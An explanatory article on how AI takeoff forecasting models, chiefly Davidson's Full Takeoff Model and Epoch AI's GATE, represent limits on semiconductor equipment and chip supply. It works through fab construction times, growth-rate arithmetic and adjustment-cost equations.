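# How AI takeoff models treat the growth of semiconductor equipment supply

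## From chipmaking machines to computing power: what a model has to represent

An AI takeoff model is a set of equations for forecasting how quickly AI will go from doing a modest share of human cognitive work to doing all of it, a period called the takeoff. Most of these models tie AI capabilities to computing power, so they have to assume how much computing power the world can add each year. That power comes from specialised chips. A small number of factories (fabs) make the chips, using machines that a handful of companies build slowly and in small numbers. The industry calls these machines semiconductor equipment, or tools. An assumption about growth in computing power therefore implies one about how fast tool supply can grow, sometimes without the modeller intending it.

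### The supply chain, from parts to data centres

The most demanding tool is the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine, which prints the finest patterns on a chip and which only the Dutch company ASML makes. Dylan Patel, head of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, described how it is made in a March 2026 podcast interview. The light source, which hits each falling droplet of tin three times with a laser, comes from San Diego. The stage that carries the mask, a stencil of the chip's design, comes from Connecticut. The wafer stage and the optics come from Europe, and each machine needs about 18 mirrors that the German firm Carl Zeiss makes in what Patel calls an artisanal way. ASML assembles the machine in the Netherlands, takes it apart again and flies it to the customer, where reassembly and testing take many months.

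Lithography is only one step in making a chip, which can take more than a thousand steps, according to OECD figures in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026). The machines for depositing, etching and inspecting material come mainly from Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron and KLA. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of chokepoints in the supply chain, reports that five firms sell about 70 percent of all wafer-fab equipment.

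A fab has to be built before tools can be installed in it. Patel puts construction at two to three years, while the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives three to five, perhaps because they count from different starting points. Either way, a fab takes far longer than a data centre, which Patel says a company can build in under a year. Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026), in *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, found that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips, could not add enough capacity that year because it had run short of cleanroom, the dust-free floor space where tools stand, so more tools alone would not have helped.

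Inside the fab, the tools turn blank discs of silicon into wafers covered with chips. A wafer of the "3 nm" generation, among the most advanced in mass production, goes through about 70 rounds of lithography, some 20 of them on EUV machines. Besides this logic silicon, an AI chip needs high-bandwidth memory, which feeds it data, and advanced packaging, which joins memory and logic into one unit. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that fabs make the logic about 16 weeks before a finished chip ships, and that packaging happens about 8 weeks before. The chips go into data centres and add to the compute stock, the total capacity of all chips in use. For a sense of its size, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the cumulative capacity of AI chips sold or delivered at the equivalent of more than 15 million H100s, the Nvidia chip usually used as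 the unit of comparison.

### Stocks, flows and a worked example

Two quantities in this chain, installed tools and the compute stock, accumulate from year to year. Patel counts 250 to 300 EUV machines that the industry already has, while ASML can make about 70 a year. The other quantities are yearly flows of tools delivered, wafers processed and chips shipped. Deliveries add to the installed tools, which determine how many wafers are processed, and the chips from those wafers add to the compute stock.

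Epoch AI writes the last of these steps as an equation in the documentation for GATE, its model of AI and the economy:

change in compute stock per year = I × H − δ × Q

Here, I is the investment that turns into chips, H is the computing power a dollar buys, Q is the present stock, and δ is the fraction of the stock that wears out each year.

A jump in tool deliveries affects the compute stock late and much more weakly, because deliveries add to the stock of working machines, whose output then adds to the compute stock. In an invented example, an industry has 280 machines at work and receives 70 more a year. A machine that arrives in one year starts work at the beginning of the next, and each working machine makes one unit of computing power a year. Nothing wears out and chips do not improve. The compute stock starts at 420 units, the amount the industry would have made if it had grown from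 nothing by 70 machines a year. From year 1 on, deliveries rise by half, to 105 a year.

| Year | Chip output, 70 deliveries a year | Chip output, 105 deliveries a year | Gain in output | Gain in compute stock at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 280 | 280 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 350 | 385 | 10% | 3% |
| 3 | 420 | 490 | 17% | 7% |
| 4 | 490 | 595 | 21% | 11% |
| 5 | 560 | 700 | 25% | 14% |

A 50 percent increase in deliveries raises the compute stock by 3 percent after two years and 14 percent after five. If the extra machines had to wait for a new fab, every gain in the table would appear a few rows further down.

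The example overstates how much the existing stock of AI chips dilutes a change in chip output. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, which means that about two thirds of the capacity at the end of that year was less than a year old. A change in chip output therefore shows up in the compute stock quickly. The stock of installed tools turns over far more slowly, and most of the dilution happens at that stage.

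### Takeoff and effective compute

The best-known takeoff model is the Full Takeoff Model, developed by Tom Davidson when he was a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, measures takeoff as the time from AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks to AI that could readily automate all of them, with each task weighted by its economic value in 2020. "Readily" means that firms could profitably make the necessary changes within a year if they prioritized them. He concedes that the 20 percent starting point is fairly arbitrary. He chose it because a single success such as self-driving cars might be enough to reach 5 percent, while the world might already have changed radically by 50 percent.

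His measure of progress is effective compute, which is physical computing power multiplied by a factor for the efficiency of the software. If better algorithms let a developer get the same result from a tenth of the operations, each operation counts as ten. For the largest training run in the world (training is the process that produces an AI model), the quantity breaks into three parts:

effective compute = software efficiency × operations per dollar × dollars spent

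Chip output limits how much developers can spend on training, because they can spend more only if more chips are made or other users give theirs up. It also limits automation directly, because automating a task takes both an AI that can do it and enough chips to run that AI. Davidson's longer *Takeoff speeds report* gives an extreme example: if an AI can do half of all cognitive tasks but the world has only enough computing power to run one copy, half of cognitive tasks have not been automated. In his simulations, the chips needed to run the AI are rarely the constraint, because a world that can train such a system usually has enough chips to run a great many copies. Chip supply therefore matters mostly through its effect on training.

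### Reading a growth rate

Davidson reports every growth rate as an instantaneous rate, meaning one that compounds continuously. It looks like an ordinary yearly percentage and is always somewhat stronger. For an instantaneous rate g, written as a decimal:

- level after t years = starting level × e^(g × t)
- growth over one year = e^g − 1
- doubling time in years = 0.693 / g

To go the other way, g is the natural logarithm of the yearly multiple.

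| Instantaneous rate | Growth over one year | Doubling time | Time to grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.1% | 13.9 years | 46 years |
| 22% | 24.6% | 3.2 years | 10.5 years |
| 50% | 65% | 1.4 years | 4.6 years |
| 92% | 151% (2.5 times) | 9 months | 2.5 years |
| 110% | 200% (3 times) | 7.6 months | 2.1 years |

At low rates, the difference between instantaneous and ordinary annual growth rates is small over a single year, but it compounds. Over ten years, a quantity grows by a factor of 9 at an instantaneous rate of 22 percent and by a factor of 7.3 at an ordinary rate of 22 percent. Instantaneous rates are useful because when three quantities are multiplied together, as in the equation for effective compute, the growth rate of the product is the sum of their growth rates.

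The *Takeoff speeds report* gives an example in which spending on training grows at 30 percent a year, operations per dollar at 40 percent and software efficiency at 40 percent. These rates compound continuously, so effective compute grows at their sum, 110 percent, which triples it every year. A millionfold increase then takes about 12.6 years, rather than the nearly 19 it would take if 110 percent were an ordinary yearly rate. The same calculation gives a rough idea of how much chip supply can matter. If a chip shortage cut spending growth from 30 percent to 10, the millionfold increase would take a little over 15 years. That delay is smaller than a two-thirds cut might suggest, because operations per dollar and software efficiency would keep growing at the same rates.

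### Ways to put the limit into a model

No model represents every mirror and cleanroom in the supply chain, so modelers have to simplify. One way to compare their simplifications is to ask what happens in each model if buyers suddenly offer twice as much money for AI chips.

A model can assume a fixed growth rate, so that output rises by the same percentage each year regardless of what anyone pays. Davidson's model treats worldwide spending on chips in roughly this way. Readers can see the number and dispute it, which is an advantage, but that one number has to represent fabs, tools, parts and skilled workers.

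GATE instead has an adjustment cost, an extra expense that rises with the speed of expansion, so doubling spending buys more chips but fewer than twice as many. This is closer to how most industries behave. Its weakness is that it lets enough money buy almost any speed of expansion, when probably no amount could produce a trained optics specialist at Zeiss within a month.

A model can also include a time delay, so that no extra chips arrive for some years and then all of them do. Davidson's model has a delay between hardware research and the resulting chips, because a new design sometimes needs an upgraded or entirely new fab. A delay doesn't change the eventual level of output, and it would matter little over a thirty-year forecast. It matters more in Davidson's simulations, where the median takeoff lasts about three years, which is as long as it takes to build a fab.

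Some modellers set the path of computing power in advance, so neither spending nor AI progress within the model affects chip supply. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) focuses on AI that automates software research and leaves out the automation of hardware research and production. Eli Lifland, one of its builders, raised his own estimate of the chance that superintelligence follows within three years of fully automated coding to 60 percent, from the model's 43 percent. He gave the missing hardware automation as one of his main reasons.

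Lastly, AI can itself speed up production, which makes the growth rate an output of the model. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes the feedback loops that could do this. In the familiar software loop, AI writes better algorithms, which make better AI. Forethought's companion piece, *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate*, names two more, one through chip technology and one through chip production. In the production loop, AI or robots might help build fabs and tools. In a model with that loop, doubling spending matters less than how much of the work AI can do.

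These choices can go together, and Davidson's model already combines a growth rate with a delay.

### More AI compute without more tools

Tool supply limits AI compute less directly than the chain suggests, because the computing power of the AI chips made in a year is itself a product of three things:

new AI compute = wafers made × share of wafers that go to AI × computing power per wafer

Making more wafers usually requires more tools, though output can rise somewhat without them. TSMC expected to run its 3 nm lines above their nominal capacity in the second half of 2026, partly by moving some steps to other fabs, and ASML's newer machines process more wafers per hour than its older ones.

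AI can get a larger share of chip production without any new tools. In 2024 and 2025 the four leading American designers of AI chips used only about 11 percent of the world's leading-edge logic wafers, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). They could get more by outbidding the makers of phones and PCs. Chiam and colleagues calculate that a quarter of the 3 nm wafers that smartphones were due to use in 2026 would make about 700,000 of Nvidia's Rubin chips, if enough memory and packaging were available. That condition would be hard to meet because AI chips already used more than 90 percent of high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging in 2025, which left almost no other buyers to outbid. Memory makers can convert ordinary memory lines, but high-bandwidth memory uses roughly three times as much wafer capacity for each bit.

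Better chips raise the computing power of each wafer. In one common number format, Nvidia's A100 performs about 312 trillion operations a second, and its Blackwell chips, two generations later, perform more than 1,000 trillion. Part of that gain comes from design and part from finer manufacturing, which needs newer tools but not necessarily more of them. Patel thinks these figures understate the gain, because a denser chip moves more of its data internally instead of over slow links to other chips. But a new chip often takes up more silicon than the old one, in which case the gain per wafer is smaller than the gain per chip.

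A single developer can also acquire a larger share of the AI chips that already exist. This can make the largest training run bigger very quickly, but it adds nothing to the total stock of compute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an estimate that one company may own between 10 and 40 percent of the world's data-centre AI chips at any time.

These factors explain how AI compute could grow so much faster than the supply of tools. Epoch AI finds that quarterly additions of AI computing capacity have grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, while Patel expects ASML's output of EUV machines to rise from about 70 to 80 in a year. AI's growing share of wafers is the source of growth that runs out. Chiam and colleagues put AI's share of TSMC's 3 nm output at just under 60 percent in 2026 and project 86 percent for 2027. Their figures cover one generation of chips and include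 the processors and networking parts that surround the AI chips, so they are not exactly comparable with Epoch AI's 11 percent. Still, a share of 11 percent can grow ninefold before it reaches the whole supply, while a share of 86 percent can grow by only about a sixth.

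## Davidson's Full Takeoff Model: chip output grows about 22% a year

Once AI chips take nearly all of the world's advanced wafers, AI computing power can grow only through better chips or more of them. Davidson's Full Takeoff Model has a separate growth rate for each. He estimates that the world's chip output could grow by 22 percent a year, compounded continuously, if everyone involved tried as hard as they could. Output would then double in a little over three years. A shortage of chipmaking tools would affect the model mainly through this growth rate, but Davidson estimated it without data on how many tools the industry can build.

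### Counting chips instead of dollars

Of the three factors in effective compute (software efficiency, operations per dollar and dollars spent), Davidson splits the last in two:

spending on the largest run = worldwide spending on computing power × share of the world's computing power used in that run

His growth estimates for both parts apply after what he calls wake-up, when governments and large firms grasp AI's economic and strategic value and start investing as fast as they can. In his simulations, wake-up happens when AI could readily automate 6 percent of cognitive tasks. When he wrote, he thought investors were far from that point. The semiconductor industry had sales of about $550 billion a year, perhaps $20 billion of it from AI chips, while he expected AI to add tens of trillions of dollars a year to the world economy before it could do every cognitive task.

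After wake-up, buyers want to spend more on AI chips than the industry can supply. The *Takeoff speeds report* gives the example of a customer who wants $100 billion of AI chips when Nvidia's data-centre business sells about $10 billion a year. That customer could bid up prices or settle for chips poorly suited to AI, but couldn't get ten times as many AI chips. Davidson tries to leave price rises out, because paying more for the same chip adds no computing power. He therefore reads "$ on FLOP globally" (worldwide spending on computing operations) as the number of chips the world makes, and "FLOP/$" as the computing power of each chip.

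Davidson calls this a bold assumption and admits that this part of the framework "feels conceptually confused". Chip numbers and chip quality are hard to separate when a new fab makes a more advanced kind of chip, because the fab adds computing power through both. Buyers have also probably paid more per chip over time, so some of the past growth in spending reflects quality. Davidson suspects that he gives too much credit to quantity. Correcting this would slightly lower his forecast for chip numbers and raise the one for chip quality, and he guesses that the net effect would be small.

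The distinction matters more for tool supply, because a finer manufacturing process and a second identical production line can add the same computing power but require very different machines.

The share of computing power going to one training run can rise quickly, but only for a while. Drew Lohn of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimated for Davidson that the world's discrete graphics chips could perform about 2 × 10²⁸ operations in a year. Davidson guessed a single run could use at most a tenth of the world's yearly capacity, for example by using 30 percent of all chips for four months. The largest public run in mid-2022 used about 2 × 10²⁴ operations, which left room for a thousandfold increase or more. He expected that room to shrink to between tenfold and a hundredfold by 2030, because training budgets were growing faster than chip supply.

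Davidson gives inconsistent figures for how fast the share rises. The *Takeoff speeds report* uses 75 percent a year in its totals but 110 percent in the passage that derives the estimate. The published summary equates a yearly tripling with 72 percent, but the correct figure is 110 percent with continuous compounding. A tenfold rise takes three years at 75 percent and two at 110 percent.

Once the share reaches its limit, spending on the largest run can grow only as fast as global chip output does. In Davidson's simple version without AI automation, effective compute grows fivefold a year at first and about 2.5-fold a year afterwards. The 22 percent annual growth in the number of chips accounts for roughly a quarter of that slower growth, and better chips and software account for the rest.

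### Four kinds of evidence

Davidson looked for cases of rapid industry growth. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, he took a range of growth rates from each case, sometimes lower than the growth he had measured, and averaged the midpoints of three of these ranges.

| Evidence | Growth rate found | Range Davidson took from it | Midpoint in the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semiconductor industry revenue | 6% (2012–20), 18% (2018–20) | 5–20% | left out |
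| TSMC revenue | 14% (2011–21), 29% (2019–21) | 15–30% | 22.5% |
| Munitions output in the Second World War | mostly 20–45% | 20–30% | 25% |
| Time to build a fab | 14–35% | 10–25% | 17.5% |

The three midpoints average 21.7 percent, which Davidson rounded to 22. He left out total industry revenue because weak demand had held it back, which would not happen after wake-up. He also considered the AI chip market, which was growing about 30 percent a year, but found it unconvincing as evidence because AI chips were probably displacing other chips on existing production lines.

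TSMC seemed a better guide because a single company can grow at its rivals' expense, so demand limits it less. Its capital spending grew 35 percent a year from 2018 to 2022, which suggested to Davidson that rising prices did not explain most of its revenue growth. But its workforce grew only 8 percent a year, and he doubted that output could grow 30 percent a year for long without faster hiring. He also noted that TSMC could hire experts away from competitors. TSMC can similarly outgrow its toolmakers by buying a larger share of their machines, but the world's chipmakers together already buy all of them.

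The munitions figures come from an industry that suddenly faced enormous demand, which is the situation Davidson wants to forecast. American munitions output grew at up to 80 percent, though from a much lower base relative to the economy. Much of the wartime growth came from refitting existing factories. Davidson points out that ordinary factories cannot be converted to make advanced chips, so he used only the lower part of the range.

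These judgments affect the result somewhat. The midpoints of the unadjusted ranges would average 26 percent, and adding industry revenue to Davidson's own three midpoints would lower the average to 19 percent. He describes all the numbers in this part of the report as "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data" and says one significant figure would suit them better than two, which would round his estimate to 20 percent.

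Davidson would be surprised if the true figure were below 10 percent or above 40 percent. Growth below 10 percent seems too slow to him for a world doing its best to expand. Growth above 40 percent would double production in less than 21 months, which he finds hard to believe for such a complicated process that needs workers with rare skills. He doesn't base either limit on a measurement of chipmaking capacity.

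### Construction time and doubling time

Fab construction, in the last row of the table, is the evidence closest to tool supply. Davidson found estimates of two to five years for building a fab, and more recent estimates from Patel and the *International AI Safety Report* fall in the same range. He then assumed that the number of fabs doubles in the time it takes to build one, because the people at each existing fab help to build another and train a new workforce to run it. Davidson calls this assumption aggressive. It implies growth of 35 percent a year if a fab takes two years to build (0.693 divided by two) and 14 percent if it takes five (0.693 divided by five).

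The trouble is that construction time is a delay, and growth also depends on how many fabs the industry builds at once. Suppose a fab takes three years to build. Every fab under construction today will be open three years from now, and no fab begun later will be. The number of fabs therefore doubles only if the industry has as many under construction as in operation. For steady growth:

growth rate = ln(1 + fabs under construction ÷ fabs in operation) ÷ construction time

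| Fabs under construction per fab in operation | Built in 2 years | Built in 3 years | Built in 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 11% | 7% | 4% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 14% | 8% |
| 1 (Davidson's assumption) | 35% | 23% | 14% |
| 2 | 55% | 37% | 22% |

Construction times alone don't determine the growth rate, which also depends on how many projects builders, engineers and toolmakers could handle at once. Even if fabs take five years to build, output could grow 22 percent a year if the industry has two fabs under construction for every one in operation. If fabs take two years, growth could be only 11 percent if the industry has one under construction for every four in operation.

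To double the number of equipped fabs in three years, toolmakers must deliver as many machines in that time as chipmakers already have at work. To double it again in the next three years, they must deliver twice as many. In the invented industry described earlier, with 280 machines at work and 70 deliveries a year, growth of 22 percent takes 69 new machines in the first year, which the existing delivery rate covers, but 166 in the fifth. Chip output can temporarily grow faster than tool deliveries, but steady growth at 22 percent eventually requires deliveries to grow at 22 percent too, unless each machine processes more wafers.

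Dropping the fab estimate would barely change Davidson's result of about 22 percent a year, since the TSMC and munitions figures alone average 24 percent. But neither figure shows how fast toolmakers can expand.

### The ceiling on spending

Chip output can't outgrow the world economy forever, so Davidson caps spending on computing power at 10 percent of world output, or about $10 trillion a year when he wrote. He starts from the roughly 60 percent of output that goes to wages. If AI did the work that human brains do now, he reasons, the world might pay a similar share for the chips to run it. He then cuts the figure to 10 percent to allow for other costs of running AI and for the possibility that AI labour earns less than human labour. An earlier draft evidently had a higher cap, because the question "Why 30%?" still appears immediately after the 10 percent figure in the *Takeoff speeds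 report*.

The ceiling rarely matters in the simulations, because AI can typically do all cognitive tasks before spending reaches it. Semiconductor sales of $550 billion were about half a percent of world output. Even if all those chips counted toward the ceiling, the share would take about 15 years to reach 10 percent at Davidson's rates, with the economy growing at 3 percent. Counting only AI chips, a much smaller base, it would take longer.

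The ceiling is an amount of money, but the growth rate refers to the number of chips. If a shortage doubled the price of chips, spending would reach the ceiling of 10 percent of world output with half as many chips. Leaving out prices therefore makes the ceiling look further away than it might be in the conditions Davidson has in mind.

### Better chips, and the wait for them

Improvements in the chips themselves come from a separate equation for hardware research and development. Davidson uses a semi-endogenous growth model, a standard tool in economics for fields in which each advance takes more effort than the last. Its central relation is simple:

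growth in operations per dollar = r × growth in cumulative research spending

Each doubling of cumulative spending on the research produces r doublings of computing power per dollar. For graphics chips between 2006 and 2022, cumulative spending grew 5.4 percent a year and operations per dollar grew 28 percent, so the *Takeoff speeds report* puts r at 5.2. Estimates from other periods and data range from 4.3 (2008 to 2018) to 7.1 (1970 to 2008). In the full model, r falls towards zero as chips approach physical limits.

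Davidson guesses that research spending would grow 17 percent a year after wake-up. His evidence includes spending on American defence research, which grew 15 percent a year from 1950 to 1962, and research spending at Nvidia and ASML, which grew 19 and 17 percent a year from 2016 to 2021. He therefore uses ASML's research spending to help estimate the growth of chip quality, but he does not use its machine output to estimate the growth in chip numbers.

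Once cumulative research spending grows at 17 percent a year, operations per dollar grow at 88 percent a year (17 times 5.2), doubling about every nine months. Growth reaches that rate slowly because a larger yearly budget adds little at first to decades of past spending. If spending has long grown at 5 percent a year, the accumulated total is about 20 times the yearly budget. After three years of faster spending growth, the total is growing at only 7 percent, so operations per dollar grow at 36 percent. Davidson estimates that reaching the full rate takes more than ten years. He worries that this is too cautious, since funders might raise the budget in one large jump at wake-up.

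The spending data Davidson used include research on chipmaking equipment, so a more precise lithography machine counts as research progress that makes each chip better. The model represents the work of building the machine, installing it and getting it working only as a delay between the research and the first chips made with it.

Davidson set this delay at one year, an average over improvements that existing fabs can produce right away and improvements that need new fabs. A commenter asked him whether rapid gains in hardware could make the delay much longer, because the companies that make the machines might also need new factories. Davidson agreed, but he didn't estimate the effect and kept the one-year average. He added that further delays would make software more important relative to hardware, and that after the delay ends, it still takes months or years to make enough of the new chips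 to matter in the world's total.

A delay matters more when designs are improving faster. Five years before AI can do all cognitive tasks, operations per dollar double every 2.7 years in Davidson's median results. If designs improve at that speed, a one-year delay means that new chips offer about 23 percent less computing power per dollar than the latest designs would. One year before AI can do all cognitive tasks, the doubling time is 0.3 years. At that speed, chips delayed by a year would offer a tenth of the computing power per dollar of the latest designs, and a second year spent building toolmakers' factories would reduce that to a hundredth.

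A reviewer of the draft made a related argument about delays in putting AI to use. Technology can accelerate without limit, the reviewer wrote in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, only if the time between an advance and its use shrinks towards zero. A fixed wait for new chips would prevent this in hardware. Davidson expects the time needed to make new chips to slow any such acceleration, which is one reason he pays more attention to software.

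Davidson applies the delay to new designs and describes no similar delay for making more chips. Growth in chip numbers can jump to 22 percent a year as soon as wake-up happens, even though a fab ordered that day would not open for years.

### What AI automation does to chip production

As AI takes over more tasks, it does some of the research on software and chip design. Davidson assumes that the world concentrates its AI systems on those two fields, but not on manufacturing. In a footnote, the *Takeoff speeds report* states that advanced AI is "not concentrated on building new fabs and expanding the capacity of existing fabs".

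In Davidson's model, chip production speeds up only because the whole economy does, so automation gives toolmakers and fab builders the same boost as every other industry. The 22 percent growth rate consists of 3 percentage points from ordinary world economic growth and 19 from the rising share of output that goes to chips. If automation raises economic growth from 3 percent to 5, growth in chip output rises from 22 percent to 24.

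In the simplest version of the model, AI's contribution to economic growth is half the share of cognitive tasks it has automated, multiplied by the growth rate of effective compute. If effective compute grows at 100 percent a year, automating 45 percent of tasks adds about 22 percentage points to growth, as much as human investment adds to the growth of chip output. In hardware and software research, AI overtakes growing human investment sooner, at about 25 percent of tasks. Bottlenecks from work that AI cannot do would raise both thresholds.

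Davidson calls his treatment of manufacturing conservative, because much AI labour would go into making chips if demand for computing power were very high. That seems right early in a takeoff, but the assumption becomes generous towards the end. The table below adds 19 percent to the growth of the world economy in his median results.

| Years before AI can do all cognitive tasks | Doubling time of world output | Growth of world output | Implied growth of chip output |
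|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8.4 years | 8% | 27% |
| 2 | 2.4 years | 29% | 48% |
| 1 | 0.7 years | 99% | 118% |

At 118 percent, chip output would more than triple in a year. The numbers are rough, since Davidson takes the median of each quantity separately and thinks the economic growth rates are too high because the model has no lag in deploying AI. Still, they show how much the link to the wider economy can speed up chip production. If AI transformed law and software, the economy might grow explosively without any more people able to polish mirrors for lithography machines, yet chip output in the model would still speed up.

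Davidson expects AI to raise fab throughput and speed up the construction of new fabs around the time it can do all cognitive tasks. The model's equations don't include these effects, though he addressed production more directly in later work on feedback loops. The equations also leave out investors' motives, so spending after wake-up follows a preset path instead of responding to profit. In *Comments from Ryan*, Greenblatt judged Epoch AI's later GATE model better at showing how AI revenue pays for more fabs.

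### A three-year takeoff, and what changes it

The length of takeoff depends on how far effective compute has to grow and how fast it grows. Davidson calls the distance the effective FLOP gap, meaning how many times more effective compute it takes to train AI that can do all cognitive tasks than AI that can do 20 percent of them. His best guess is a factor of 10,000, or four orders of magnitude, though he considers one to eight orders of magnitude plausible.

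A simple calculation with human investment alone gives a takeoff of about eight years. Adding bottlenecks and other complications lengthens it to 12 years, and adding AI automation shortens it to five. Davidson and his collaborators also ran a Monte Carlo analysis of 10,000 simulations with randomly drawn inputs. The median takeoff was 2.9 years, with one simulation in ten below 0.8 years and one in ten above 12.5. The median is shorter than five years partly because the team redrew inputs that implied AI could already readily automate more than 1 percent of the economy or 5 percent of research and development, which lowered the median gap to 3.3 orders of magnitude. After informally adjusting for what the model leaves out, Davidson kept a median of three years but widened the range, with a one-in-ten chance of more than 20 years.

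The team tested each input by moving it from a value that slows takeoff to one that speeds it up, keeping the others fixed. Davidson ranks the seven most important inputs, and neither growth in chip output nor the hardware delay is among them. The top two are the effective compute needed for AI that can do everything and the size of the gap. Next come the penalty for running research projects in parallel and the returns to software research. The last three concern how easily AI can automate research, how much the remaining human tasks hold research back, and how far extra thinking time can replace training. Davidson's summary does not give the size of each effect, so it does not show how far below seventh place chip output growth and the hardware delay fall.

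Chip output matters little here, probably because it grows slowly relative to the gap. At 22 percent a year, it grows by a factor of 1.9 over three years, which is less than 0.3 orders of magnitude, while the median gap is 3.3. Annual growth of 10 or 40 percent would change a three-year takeoff only modestly. A short takeoff depends mostly on better software, better chips and a larger share of existing chips for the biggest training run. The economic boost to chip production comes largely at the end, when little of the gap remains.

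However, the reviewer of the draft identified a weakness in the ranking. Changing one input while the rest stay at their default values can mislead if that input's effect depends on the others. The reviewer asked for each input's average effect across many settings of the rest, and for tests of pairs of inputs. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, which presents the code and results Epoch produced for Davidson, itself calls the exercise a "superficial sensitivity analysis".

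Chip output is a good candidate for such an interaction. If developers already use nearly as large a share of the world's chips as they can, they have to wait for new ones. In a slow takeoff, growth in chip output has time to compound. Over 12.5 years, growth of 22 percent a year multiplies output by about 16, or 1.2 orders of magnitude, compared with 3.5 times at 10 percent a year. The Monte Carlo analysis cannot isolate this effect because Davidson built in a strong correlation between investment growth in different areas.

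The reviewer also said the equations might have the wrong form, and compared the project to forecasting the industrial revolution in 1750. One proposed check was to start the model in 2012 and see how well it predicted the next ten years of AI progress. That would still be a weak test of the 22 percent growth rate, because the rate describes an all-out expansion that had not yet begun. Davidson's strongest case for a slow takeoff includes the possibility that he has overestimated this rate, since the chip industry is so complex that increasing fab production is "really hard".

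## Epoch AI's GATE model: faster expansion at a steeply rising price

After wake-up in Davidson's model, chip output grows at 22 percent a year plus whatever boost the wider economy provides, and offering more money doesn't speed it up. In GATE, a model of AI and the world economy that Epoch AI released in March 2025, buyers can instead add computing power as quickly as they like, but the price of each chip rises steeply with the speed of expansion. At the default settings, doubling the compute stock in a year costs about ten times the chips' normal price. This price increase alone represents everything that slows the chip industry's growth, including the supply of chipmaking tools.

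### A planner with the world's budget

Epoch AI's technical paper *GATE* (2025) models a world economy controlled by an imaginary planner, who knows in advance how AI will develop and tries to maximise the lifetime welfare of a typical household. Each year the planner divides world output, which starts at $110 trillion, between consumption, ordinary capital such as buildings and machinery, AI chips, and research on better hardware and software. The planner also decides how to split the available computing power between training AI systems and running them.

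More training compute lets AI do more tasks. At the default settings, AI can do 10 percent of all economic tasks in 2025, and it can do all of them, including the physical tasks that Davidson left out, once training reaches about 3 × 10³⁶ effective operations. The largest training run at the start uses 5 × 10²⁵ operations, so effective compute must grow by almost 11 orders of magnitude to reach full automation, and nearly all the automation happens in the last six. The planner uses the computing power not needed for training to run "digital workers", which do the tasks that AI has learned. Tasks that only people can do limit total output, because the economy needs some of every task. As output rises, the planner has more to spend on chips.

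GATE's planner therefore chooses how much to spend on chips, while Davidson set the path of that spending in advance. The planner keeps buying chips until the cost of one more outweighs the extra consumption it will eventually make possible.

### What speed costs

The equation for the compute stock given earlier included I, the investment that turns into chips. GATE's equation 7 gives the total amount the planner has to spend to get that much:

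I_Q = Q ÷ (χ × a × H) × [(1 + a × I_q × H ÷ Q)^χ − 1]

- I_Q is total spending on chips per year, in dollars.
- I_q is what the same chips would cost at their normal price, without any rush (the I of the earlier equation).
- Q is the compute stock, measured in operations per year.
- H is the number of operations per year that a dollar buys at the normal price.
- a is the adjustment timescale, in years. A longer timescale means that costs start to climb at a lower speed of expansion.
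- χ (the Greek letter chi) is the exponent, which sets how steeply they climb.

The equation is easier to read as a multiple of the normal price. Let x be the computing power added in a year as a share of the existing stock, so that x = I_q × H ÷ Q. At the normal price, those chips would cost x × Q ÷ H. Dividing total spending by this amount removes Q and H:

cost multiple = [(1 + a × x)^χ − 1] ÷ (χ × a × x)

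When x is very small, the multiple is close to 1, so slow buyers pay about the normal price. With the default timescale of 2 years and the default exponent of 4, the multiple at x = 1 is (3⁴ − 1) ÷ 8, or 10. The stock's growth rate is x minus 0.3, because 30 percent of the stock wears out each year.

| Computing power added per year, as a share of the stock (x) | Growth of the stock over one year | Average cost multiple | Cost multiple for the last chip |
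|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | none | 2.3 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 1.2 times | 3.75 | 8 |
| 1 | 2 times | 10 | 27 |
| 1.4 | 3 times | 18.5 | 55 |
| 2 | 5.5 times | 39 | 125 |

The last column is the slope of the cost curve, (1 + a × x)^(χ − 1). It matters most to the planner, who decides whether one more chip is worth buying. When the stock doubles every year, one more chip costs 27 times the normal price, because buying it also raises the cost of all the others.

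If the stock is already doubling every year and buyers suddenly offer twice as much money, they get 28 percent more chips. When the stock is growing faster, the response is weaker, and buyers need about 16 times the money to get twice the chips.

### Where the defaults come from

Epoch AI lets users choose a timescale between 1 and 4 years and an exponent between 3 and 5. Even within these ranges, the cost multiple varies enormously, as the table below shows for a stock that doubles every year (x = 1).

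| Exponent | Timescale of 1 year | Timescale of 2 years | Timescale of 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.3 | 4.3 | 10.3 |
| 4 | 3.75 | 10 | 39 |
| 5 | 6.2 | 24 | 156 |

The timescale rests on *No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey 2021), a policy brief from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology that examined 635 fabs built on new sites between 1990 and 2020. The average time from the start of construction to the start of production was 682 days, with regional averages from 584 days in Japan to 781 in Southeast Asia. The GATE paper gives the range as 1.6 to 2.2 years and rounds the typical figure to 2.

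The true wait is usually longer, because VerWey's figures leave out permits and other work before construction. VerWey puts the usual time to build a fab at two to four years. The average construction time in the United States also rose, from 665 days in the 1990s to 918 in the 2010s. However, the sample excludes extensions to existing fabs, which TSMC and Samsung often build instead of starting on a new site.

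A bigger problem is that a construction time can't show how costs rise when everybody builds at once. Davidson made a similar leap from construction time to growth rate when he assumed that the number of fabs doubles in the time it takes to build one. GATE uses construction time to set the cost of expanding quickly. According to the paper, one divided by the timescale is the rate at which the stock can grow before adjustment costs become significant. For a timescale of 2 years, that rate is 50 percent a year. But adjustment costs are already significant at that rate, because the average chip costs 3.75 times the normal price if the planner adds 50 percent of the stock in a year.

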